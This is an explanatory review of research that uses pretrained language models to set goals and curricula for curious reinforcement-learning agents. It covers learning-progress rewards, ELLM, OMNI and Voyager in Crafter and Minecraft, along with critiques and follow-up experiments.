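# Can pretrained language models supply an AI agent's curiosity? ELLM, OMNI, Voyager and their critics

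## What is curiosity in a learning machine, and why look for it in a language model?

In machine learning, curiosity is a family of methods that let an agent decide what to try when no one has given it a task. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Researchers have built curious agents since about 1990, mostly by having the program reward itself for encountering or learning something new. Since 2023, several groups have instead asked a large language model, a program trained mainly on human-written text, what would be worth doing next. ELLM and Voyager take their goals from a language model, while OMNI uses one to select the tasks worth practising.

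### Rewards from outside and from inside

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that determines its action from what it observes. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes the usual procedure as hill-climbing plus random exploration. The algorithm varies the current policy at random, checks which variations received more reward, and shifts the policy toward them.

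A hill-climbing algorithm can improve only if some of its attempts earn more reward than others. Oudeyer gives the example of a humanoid robot whose engineer wants it to push a ball that is out of reach. The robot could do this by moving a joystick that controls a toy crane, which pushes the ball. If the engineer rewards the robot only when the ball moves, nearly every random arm movement earns zero, since most never touch the joystick, and the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports the same failure in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal in any trial.

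The usual remedy is intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent gives itself for exploring or learning, independent of any outside task. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, compares intrinsic and extrinsic motivation using two students, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting (intrinsic) and one who does it for the grade (extrinsic). Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, combine the two kinds of reward as r = r_e + β·r_i, where r_e comes from the environment, r_i comes from the agent itself, and β sets the weight of r_i. In Burda and colleagues' maze, adding an intrinsic reward typically brought the agent to the goal every time.

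An agent can also learn from the intrinsic reward alone. Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 environments with no external reward, and one version of their curious agent scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest this is partly because designers lay out games so that a player who keeps looking for something new also makes progress. If so, the designers had already built human judgement of what is interesting into the test.

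### Surprise and learning progress

The older of the two classic intrinsic rewards is prediction error. The agent has a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and it earns a reward when a prediction is wrong. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recalls his first system of this type, from 1990, which was based on the optimistic assumption that the model would improve wherever its error was high. A common measure of the error is surprisal, −log p(s | model), where p is the probability that the model gave to the observation s in advance. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An observation that the model gave a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one that it gave a quarter has 2 bits, and one that it considered certain has 0.

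The assumption fails wherever the world is random. An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching a television showing static, since no amount of learning makes the next image predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after a long enough run. Even with a perfect predictive model, the agent still receives an average reward equal to the entropy, or amount of randomness, of what happens next. The same problem can arise without real randomness if the model is too weak to predict its surroundings or the agent sees only part of them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves, whose pixels stay hard to predict and have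 no bearing on anything the agent does.

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed to reward improvement in the model instead of its errors. This quantity is learning progress. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the formula, which in simplified notation reads:

learning progress = log p(s | model after) − log p(s | model before)

Both terms concern the same observation s, and "before" and "after" refer to the model's update on seeing it.

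Suppose an agent faces a screen whose pixels turn black or white by coin flip, and a door that always opens when pushed. At first, the agent's predictive model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. With practice, the probability it gives to the door opening rises, while the probability it gives to each pixel colour stays at 0.5.

| What happens | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
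|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin-flip pixel turns white | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The door opens, early on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 |
| The door opens, later | 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A dark room stays dark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel and the unfamiliar door are equally surprising, so a reward for surprise gives the agent no reason to prefer the door. A reward for learning progress does. The probability the agent assigns to the correct outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for the door, a gain of log2(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, but stays at 0.5 for the pixel, a gain of 0. Going from 0.8 to certainty adds the remaining 0.32 bits of the door's original 1 bit of surprise, after which the agent has no reason to stay. An agent rewarded for surprise always has a reason to watch the screen, because each new image of 160 by 120 pixels gives it 19,200 bits. Schmidhuber uses the dark room and the screen of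 white noise as the two extremes of boredom, since neither leaves the model anything to learn. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which proposes reserving the word curiosity for systems that meet a stricter definition, describes the shift from rewarding surprise to rewarding learning progress as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

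Oudeyer and his co-workers applied the idea to skills as well as predictions. In the experiment with the ball, they let the robot set its own goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing a joystick along some path, and practise the ones it was improving at fastest. The robot started by moving its hand, which led it to discover the joystick and then the crane. Within a few hours it learned to move the ball, though nobody had marked the ball as special. Learning progress here means a rising success rate at a goal, which is also how OMNI uses the term.

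Learning progress is much harder to compute than surprise. In 2017, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* reported that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. The direct method repeatedly retrains the world model during each run and compares its predictions before and after. Hou and colleagues avoid some of this computation by using a second network to estimate how large the world model's error was before its latest update. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a network to estimate the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can, and reward the agent only for error above that estimate. In a small grid world with both learnable and purely random events, this produced a more accurate world model, and did so sooner, than rewarding raw error or visits to rarely seen places. Better engineering seems able to reduce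 the problem of noise.

### Learnable, and not worth learning

Even a perfect filter for noise would not stop an agent from pursuing tasks that are learnable but not worth doing for long. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that rearranges silverware. Each new arrangement is unfamiliar at first, and the agent gets better at it with practice, so each one produces some learning progress. The agent can then move a fork and start again.

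A defender of Schmidhuber's account could reply that a good learner would lose interest in this, because after a hundred arrangements the model should have grasped how forks behave and the next one should teach it nothing. That is true to the extent that the learner generalises, but it helps less when the agent's curriculum, the procedure that picks its next training task, tracks success on every task separately, because each new task then starts with no history. In OMNI's tests, the agent did train on trivial variants when its curriculum used learning progress alone. A large world also holds more learnable facts than any agent has time for, and learning progress ranks them by how fast the agent learns them, which indicates little about what they lead to.

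Adding a reward for novelty or diversity requires a formula to measure it, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas keep failing. They cite Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The formula agrees with real novelty in the cases its author had in mind, but the learning algorithm searches for any high score, and the easiest ones to reach are often in cases where the formula is wrong. An agent rewarded for differing from its own past can therefore produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. Similarly, the agent with the television remote can reward itself at will without making progress.

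Counting visits has the same weakness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more things than the agent could ever encounter, a count depends completely on how the designer groups them. With a fine grouping, a fork that has moved by a centimetre is a new discovery, but if the designer groups by room, nothing in the kitchen counts as new after the first visit. The choice of grouping therefore already reflects a view of what matters.

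### Human text as a source of judgement

Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune propose replacing the hand-written formula with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then put to many uses. Such a model has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring, so one can ask it which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues call a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness. It judges whether a task is worthwhile and different enough from what the agent has already learned, without anyone having to define either quality. The approach assumes that a model trained on people's text can recognise these qualities roughly as people do.

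Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes how GPT-4 replaced hand-coded rules in Go-Explore, a system that Clune and collaborators created in 2018. Go-Explore learns games by returning to saved positions and exploring from there. The original version chose which position to return to by rules such as a preference for places it had seldom visited, while the 2024 version uses GPT-4 to choose.

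If the sense of what is interesting comes from pretraining, better pretraining should sharpen it. Zhang and colleagues expect every version of OMNI to improve as foundation models advance. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold a similar view in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They state that foundation models "capture human notions of interestingness", and that more advanced models make it increasingly feasible to build open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are both new and learnable.

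Neither group claims that size alone would make an agent curious. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model trained passively on a fixed set of human data would become open-ended, because discovery depends on continually adapting to earlier findings, and people seldom record that process in full. They see the pretrained model as a guide for an agent that repeatedly tries things and learns from the evidence. The gain from scale is also an extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues base it on the scaling laws for language models, which describe how well a model predicts text. Their own tests with fixed task lists used GPT-3 in one game world and the newer GPT-4 in another, so the results do not compare a weaker model with a stronger one on the same tasks.

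If the argument holds, large language models and Schmidhuber and Oudeyer's work on learning progress each supply part of an agent's curiosity. Learning progress depends on what a particular agent can do today, so no text written beforehand contains it. But it doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning, a subject people have written about at length. OMNI therefore keeps a measure of learning progress and uses a language model to filter out tasks that are learnable but uninteresting.

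The arrangement also meets a need that Herrmann and Schmidhuber have identified. An agent choosing its next task needs to estimate its learning progress in advance, but it can measure that progress only after training, and it cannot train on every task to find out. Querying a language model gives it a rough estimate beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that this works in practice but doubt how widely it will work. What helps a person learn need not help a machine that is built differently and knows different things, and a language model has no special insight into what it is itself about to be able to learn. It is also unclear how well human writing can distinguish promising paths from dead ends in areas people have never explored. Game worlds and simulated kitchens are an easy test of that concern, because people designed them and human judgments about what is interesting suit them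 well.

### Judging goals and generating them

"Asking the model" can mean using it as a judge, which marks the tasks on a list that are worth practising, or as a goal generator, which writes tasks that nobody had listed. Hughes and colleagues describe these roles in evolutionary terms, as selecting among variants and creating them by varying what exists. OMNI has used models in both roles. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the researchers supplied the tasks and the model judged them. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with infinitely many possible tasks, GPT-4 wrote the tasks.

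A model that judges tasks from a list may accept a dull one or reject a good one, but researchers can check its verdicts against their own. It cannot add tasks to the list. A model that generates tasks can propose new ones, though some may be beyond the agent's current abilities or impossible in the environment, and the results don't show which tasks it never proposed. Each new task also needs a test of success. For the kitchen tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tests also, as code that checks, for example, whether the potato has been sliced.

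Combining a generator with a judge makes Goodhart's law a problem again. If engineers train the generator to write tasks that the judge rates as interesting, it will drift towards whatever the judge overrates. A learned judge may have fewer obvious flaws than a formula for novelty, but the generator can still exploit the ones it has. Zhang and colleagues expect this of any model that becomes a target for optimisation, including their own. They suggest correcting the judge with fresh human ratings as often as necessary, but the AI would then depend on people again when it was supposed to choose its own next task.

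## How do ELLM and OMNI let a language model steer a learning agent?

ELLM and OMNI both date from 2023 and use language models that are now several generations old. ELLM rewards the agent for doing what the model suggested. OMNI uses the model to decide how often the agent practises each task.

Both groups tested their systems in Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a simpler and faster relative of Minecraft. Every episode puts the player in a new, randomly generated world of forests, lakes and caves, and the player sees only the area nearby. There are 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. A player needs wood to build a table, a table to make a wood pickaxe, and a wood pickaxe to mine stone. The player then needs stone to build a furnace, a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Human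 experts score about 50% on Hafner's measure, which averages success rates so that rare achievements count heavily. Two agents with only an intrinsic reward scored about 2%, barely more than the 1.6% of random play.

Agents that receive the game's own reward have since become much better. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reported the first agent to earn more reward than human experts in Craftax-classic, a fast version of Crafter. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), trained at very large scale, gets almost every achievement in each episode. But those agents earn a point for each new achievement, so the game's designer has chosen what they should pursue, while ELLM's agent explores without those points.

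### ELLM: a reward for following suggestions

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a captioner, a program that reads the simulator's internal state, to turn the game into text. At each step, the captioner lists the objects in view, what the player is carrying, and any need such as hunger. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, receives this caption along with the permitted verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?". It returns a few goals, such as "chop tree" or "attack cow". The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes the outcome.

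The reward depends on how closely that description matches a suggested goal. A smaller language model converts the caption c and the goal g into vectors E(c) and E(g), with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. ELLM then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

ELLM compares the caption with every current suggestion and keeps the highest similarity score. If that score exceeds a set threshold, the agent receives it as a reward. Otherwise, the agent receives nothing. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, so an agent that chops a tree when the suggestions are "chop tree" and "drink water" receives a reward of 1. Without the threshold, the agent would also receive small rewards for actions whose descriptions only vaguely resemble a suggestion.

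Finally, ELLM removes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the current episode. When Du and colleagues left this filter out, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals. But the filter resets every episode, and the prompt includes nothing about what the agent has learned in training, so an experienced agent gets the same suggestions as a beginner in the same situation.

Du and colleagues modified Crafter so that common sense would be more useful than it is in the original game. The original has a single "do" action, which attacks if the player is facing a zombie and eats if it is a ripe plant. They replaced it with pairs of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent try nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. ELLM's agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, compared with 9 for an oracle that suggested only sensible goals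 from the game's own list and fewer than 3 for the methods that reward novelty.

One of those novelty methods rewarded any verb-noun pair that the agent tried on the right object, including nonsensical ones. Like ELLM, it rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it checked success exactly, whereas ELLM relied on similarity between texts. ELLM's advantage over it therefore comes mainly from the language model's choice of goals.

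Of the goals Codex suggested, 64.9% were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6% did not suit the situation, such as making a table without wood, and 16.4% lacked common sense, such as mining grass. The remaining 5% were impossible in Crafter, though some, like building a house, were reasonable ideas. The prompt's examples already included seven of the 15 different good actions Codex suggested, so part of its good sense came from the prompt. With a prompt that gave only two example goals and more written instructions, the share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, yet the agent explored about as well as before. An agent can evidently tolerate many bad suggestions, because a goal it cannot achieve never produces a reward and so never reinforces any behavior.

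A missing suggestion does more harm. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, although "make" was on the list of verbs and the agent needs a pickaxe to get stone, iron and diamonds. ELLM's agent therefore got no reward for making one. Du and colleagues write that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, and they attribute many of the model's errors to missing knowledge of the domain. A novelty reward would at least have rewarded the agent for making a pickaxe by accident. Du and colleagues suggest combining ELLM with such a reward, or telling the language model what the agent has achieved so far.

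The ELLM paper also tested whether the exploration helped the agent with seven specific tasks afterwards, such as making a wood sword or planting two saplings in a row. Training the same agent further on each task worked badly for every method. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old one worked better. With this second approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, but results varied greatly between runs, and the best version also received the list of subgoals for each task.

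The second environment, Housekeep, gave mixed results. A simulated robot must put misplaced household objects where people would keep them, and the correct places come from a survey of human opinion. For each pair of object and place, Du and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, whether the object belonged there, and rewarded the robot for making the placements it approved. They used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. During exploration, ELLM placed more objects correctly than the other methods in three of the rooms, but its lead was large in only two. In those two, the language model had recognised over 85% of the correct placements, compared with 50% and 67% in the others. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, it approved a vase on the living-room table, which was incorrect according to the survey.

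### OMNI: practice where there is progress and interest

OMNI starts from a record of the agent's successes, which ELLM lacks. It takes its measure of learning progress from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), in which Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to obtain 107 different items in Minecraft. They tested the agent regularly on each task and kept two running averages of its success rate. The fast average follows recent results closely, and the slow average is a smoothed copy of the fast one. While the agent is improving at a task, the fast average rises above the slow one, and the gap between them is the learning progress.

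Suppose an agent's success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 50% and stays there. In OMNI, each new test moves a fast average a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and a slow average a tenth of the way towards the fast one. After one test the averages are 0.05 and 0.005, a gap of 0.045. The gap grows to about 0.17 by the tenth test, then shrinks to about 0.01 by the fiftieth because the agent is no longer improving. Kanitscheider and colleagues use the size of the gap regardless of its direction, so the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting. When they counted only improvements, their agent repeatedly forgot and relearned many items.

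Zhang and colleagues first subtract the success that random actions would achieve, so that luck does not look like skill. Like Kanitscheider and colleagues, they also give more weight to progress on tasks that the agent still mostly fails. They pass both averages through the function

f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), with θ = 0.1

before taking the difference. Under this function a rise in success from 0 to 10% counts as 0.5, and a rise from 90% to 100% counts as about 0.01. The curriculum therefore moves on from a nearly mastered task well before the agent has perfected it.

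The language model then sorts the tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set and prompts the model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do it. If the first task is "collect wood", the model marks "collect 2 wood" and similar tasks as boring. OMNI then adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", to the interesting set and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task has a label. It multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

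An invented two-task example shows how strong this filter is. It leaves out the step where OMNI rescales progress relative to the average over all tasks.

| Task | Learning progress | Share of practice before | Verdict | New weight | Share of practice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 7 wood | 0.30 | 75% | Boring | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.10 | 25% | Interesting | 0.10 | 99.7% |

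The agent spends nearly all its time on the pickaxe, even though it is improving three times as fast at collecting wood. A wrong classification by the language model would shift the agent's time just as much in the other direction.

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI to learning progress alone and to uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, and the table gives the medians.

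| Environment | Language model | Success rate needed to count as learned | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | GPT-3 | 0.2 | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| BabyAI | GPT-4 | 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-4 | 0.6 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

OMNI removed the need to survive from Crafter and chose 15 of the remaining tasks as interesting. It added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting between 2 and 10 pieces of wood, and 1,023 dummy tasks at which the agent always failed. OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, while an agent guided by learning progress alone learned 9. Most of the 82 tasks OMNI's agent learned were boring ones that it had hardly practised. The filter did the agent little harm on this list, because making advanced tools requires collecting a lot of wood and stone anyway.

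OMNI's gain in BabyAI was smaller than the doubling from 4 to 8 suggests. Its average success rate across all 1,364 tasks was 0.75%, against 0.59% for learning progress alone. Each task was a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object or opening a door.

### Who decided what was interesting?

To check the language model's labels, Zhang and colleagues hand-wrote an oracle for Crafter and BabyAI that labelled the tasks as they would. OMNI performed almost as well with the language model as with the oracle, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that language models can capture important aspects of what people find interesting.

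The Crafter result supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 could extend a distinction people had already drawn. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the 15 interesting tasks themselves and made the boring ones by changing a number. Their prompt also contained three worked examples, one of which labelled collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting for an agent already able to collect wood. When they replaced GPT-3's labels with a much simpler program that groups task descriptions by the similarity of their wording, the agent learned just as well.

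In a harder test, the researchers combined pairs of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, into compound tasks, which they also counted as boring. In this shorter experiment, OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. The program that compares wording did clearly worse than GPT-3 this time, because a long compound sentence can look more unusual than the name of a new skill. None of the worked examples in the published Crafter prompt is a compound task, so some of the judgement here seems to have come from GPT-3 itself, although people had still decided which tasks counted as boring.

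GPT-3 labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", as most people would. But the agent didn't know English, so it treated the two phrases as unrelated and needed to practise both. Across all the tasks, OMNI then did no better than learning progress alone, with 307 tasks learned against 302. After the researchers added to the prompt that the agent did not understand language, OMNI learned 393, about the same as the oracle's 389. This is a small example of Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection that what teaches a person something may differ from what teaches a machine. People found and corrected the mismatch here, but in preliminary trials GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their labels when given the agent's differing success rates for the synonyms, so a record of the agent's results might replace some of this human correction.

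In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 wrote the tasks, which avoids the problem of a prepared list. It was given the tasks the agent could and could not do, and proposed three more at a time, such as picking up the knife or finding the coffee machine. The two comparison methods drew their tasks at random. A random task could require up to ten states of the kitchen in sequence, for example breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of these tasks were too difficult. Each method was also scored only on tasks it had sampled. The result of 13 tasks against 2 shows that GPT-4 can propose tasks at a suitable level, which is valuable when the space of tasks is infinite. But a generator of short, easy tasks might have done as well, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4's sense of what is interesting helped. A fairer test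 would have compared its tasks with random ones of similar difficulty.

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out that OMNI values each task individually and does not estimate how practising one task would help with others. Before training the agent, they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a list of 256 goals in Craftax, a larger successor to Crafter, and asked it which goals would help the agent learn which others. The model also judged what the agent should master before each goal was worth attempting. The curriculum combined these answers with measured learning progress.

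The benefit was largest when the agent had a single target. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents with this curriculum placed a furnace in 79% of attempts on average and reached the dungeon in 44%, compared with 0% and 2% for learning progress alone. Results varied widely across the five runs. When all 256 goals counted equally, a basic agent learned somewhat faster at first but ended at about the same level as with learning progress alone. An agent that could reuse its earlier skills as subroutines stayed ahead, averaging a 31.3% success rate against 25.5%.

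One of the targets was to hold 64 pieces of wood at once. The successful agents got there by practising smaller amounts first, the kind of task that OMNI's Crafter experiment defined as boring. Agents trained with the new curriculum reached the target in 17% of attempts, while those trained with learning progress alone never did. So repeating a task can waste time if an agent needs a variety of skills but help if it needs a lot of wood. Whether a task is boring therefore depends on what the agent is supposed to learn later, which isn't fixed for an agent without outside goals.

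### Keeping the judge reliable

Zhang and colleagues warned that a generator could come to exploit its judge, but their experiments hardly tested this because they trained the agent to complete tasks and did not train GPT-4 to write tasks that a judge would approve.

Other evidence suggests that a generator trained to win a judge's approval would find mistakes to exploit. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested language models as judges of new ideas for machine-learning research and found that their explanations often agreed with people's. Their final ratings, however, leaned towards "medium" novelty, and a generator would learn little from ratings that are mostly about the same.

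Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to collect fresh human ratings, an approach they call "open-endedness with human feedback". The name follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model to recognise a quality that is hard to define. Further training on the ratings could also adapt the judge to a particular field. They leave this for future work.

The choice of tasks for people to rate could matter a lot. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems did not reliably agree best with them about problems written by a language model. If the same holds for an agent's tasks, people would have to rate tasks the generator wrote, because a model that judges human-written tasks well could still judge the generator's tasks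 poorly.

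## Do goals proposed by a language model lead to anything new?

In ELLM and OMNI, a language model guides an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) relied on the language model for nearly everything. GPT-4 proposed tasks in Minecraft, wrote programs to carry them out, and checked whether they had worked. They describe an agent that "makes novel discoveries without human intervention". These discoveries were new to the agent, but not necessarily to anyone else.

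### Voyager's loop

Each round starts with a prompt that gives GPT-4 the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". The prompt lists what the agent is carrying, which blocks and creatures are nearby, how healthy and hungry it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. It also includes an instruction to propose a next task that isn't too hard. An agent in a desert might therefore collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

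GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, using ready-made commands for actions such as mining and crafting. Voyager runs the program and sends GPT-4 any error messages and feedback from the game, such as that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. Voyager also separately prompts GPT-4 to check whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, to suggest what to change. GPT-4 revises the program and tries again. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds, Voyager asks for a different one.

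Voyager stores each program that passes the check in a library, under a description of what the program does. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt, so GPT-4 can build a complicated skill out of simpler ones without any change to its weights.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. Wang and colleagues had adapted those agents to Minecraft from general designs for text tasks, and the agents had no comparable way to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs and diamond tools in one.

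Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with a random one cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%, because the agent kept facing tasks it was not ready for. A handwritten curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, partly because it did not adapt to the agent's situation. Removing the check for success cut the number of items by 73%, because Voyager then had no reliable signal for when to move on and when to try again.

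### What GPT-4 had already read

Many web pages describe Minecraft's items and recipes, so GPT-4's training data very likely explained how to make an iron pickaxe before Voyager's agent had ever made one. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested several language models on 754 questions about Minecraft recipes, and the GPT models scored far higher than the open ones. Voyager's tasks may therefore be well ordered largely because players had already worked out the order and written it down.

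One of Wang and colleagues' own tests also suggests this. They put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to make four items it had not been asked for before. Even without its library of programs, it made a golden sword, a compass and a bucket of lava in all three attempts, and a diamond pickaxe in two. The library made it faster, cutting the rounds of prompting needed for the golden sword from 30 to 18, for example. But GPT-4 succeeded in most attempts without anything the agent had discovered.

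GPT-4 sometimes proposed making things that Minecraft didn't have at the time, such as a copper sword. Wang and colleagues class this as a hallucination, which is accurate for an agent that has to make the sword. But a copper sword is also a sensible extension of the game's iron and golden swords. Voyager couldn't benefit from the idea, because an agent in a game with a fixed list of items can only make what the designers included.

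### Changing the recipes

If an agent succeeds because of what its language model has read, the agent should do much worse when the recipes the model read are wrong. Yu and Lu tested this by altering Minecraft's recipes. They compared Voyager with their own agent, ADAM, which sees its actions only as letters and has to find out what each one does. ADAM tries an action while holding various items, and GPT-4 Turbo guesses which items were necessary. ADAM then removes those items one at a time to test the guess. Both agents used GPT-4 Turbo and had 200 steps per run. The table shows the average number of steps to reach each goal, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

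| Goal | Voyager, normal recipes | Voyager, altered recipes | ADAM, normal recipes | ADAM, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3 of 3) | 95 (2 of 3) | 23 (3 of 3) | 28 (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3 of 3) | 152 (2 of 3) | 33 (3 of 3) | 52 (3 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3 of 3) | Never (0 of 3) | 53 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2 of 3) | Never (0 of 3) | 68 (3 of 3) | 109 (2 of 3) |

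Voyager was much faster than ADAM at making simple tools under the normal recipes, and much slower under the altered ones. This fits the view that Voyager was mostly applying remembered knowledge. But the comparison was unfair to Voyager in two ways. Yu and Lu left Voyager's error messages unchanged, so it may have kept receiving instructions to collect ingredients for the old recipes. ADAM could also start its experiments with any items it had already found, while Voyager had to gather everything. With only three runs per condition, it is hard to tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

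*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test in a text version of the game, where a valid action never fails by accident. A small language model first guessed the ingredients of 67 items. When an attempt failed, the researchers left the guess alone, asked the model to correct it, or used an ordinary algorithm to correct it. The algorithm discards a list of ingredients that keeps failing and borrows from similar items the agent has already made. After 3,000 steps under the normal rules, the agent had the right ingredients for 53% of the items with no correction, 57% with the model's corrections and 97% with the algorithm's. When the researchers changed many of the ingredients, the results fell to 13% with no correction and 30% with the model's corrections, but stayed at 97% with the algorithm's.

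The model in that test had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models do better. In Yu and Lu's experiments with altered recipes, GPT-4 Turbo identified the correct causes in all 35 trials once ADAM had tested its guesses, while Llama-2-70B did so in 16. So an agent built on a language model can learn facts that contradict the model's training data, provided that something makes it run experiments and keep track of the results.

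Both tests changed the recipes but not the items that could be made, so an iron pickaxe was still a sensible goal. A harder test of the model's goals would use a world full of unfamiliar objects and check whether the model could still identify which ones were worth pursuing.

### Letting the model write the world

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a successor to OMNI, removes the limit that made the copper sword a mistake. It has a language model describe a new task and then write the environment for it in Python, including the objects, how they move and what earns a reward. If the task calls for a bridge with moving segments, the code creates one. The model bases each proposal on a handful of similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures. The system then uses a second prompt to compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discards it if it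 isn't interestingly different.

A simulated robot practises each task that passes the check, starting from what it learned on the most similar earlier task. In one run, it learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected one more. After the robot failed to get through a terrain full of obstacles, the model proposed a similar course with fewer of them.

Faldor and colleagues ran 200 rounds to see where the proposals would lead over a longer period. They didn't train the robot in these rounds, and assumed it would succeed at every task. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included lifts, levers, moving goals and deliveries between rooms.

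It is unclear how new these tasks are. Faldor and colleagues searched online and did not find the same environments, but they acknowledge that they "cannot rule out" similar ones in the model's training data. Searching for exact copies is a weak test because many video games have moving platforms and levers. The simulator also limits how new the tasks can be, since it handles little besides physical objects. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own simulators.

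In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, February 2026), a language model writes practice levels for the game Craftax, based on earlier levels and on how well the agent is doing. It might give a beginner a workbench and spare materials, then take them away as the agent improves. Agents trained this way scored 48.55 on average in the normal game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. When the model had no information about the agent's performance or earlier levels, the score was 41.12, so its general knowledge of the game did not help by itself. When the model could choose a goal for each level but not change the level, the score was 42.82. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the levels, although the game engine does not let the model invent new mechanics.

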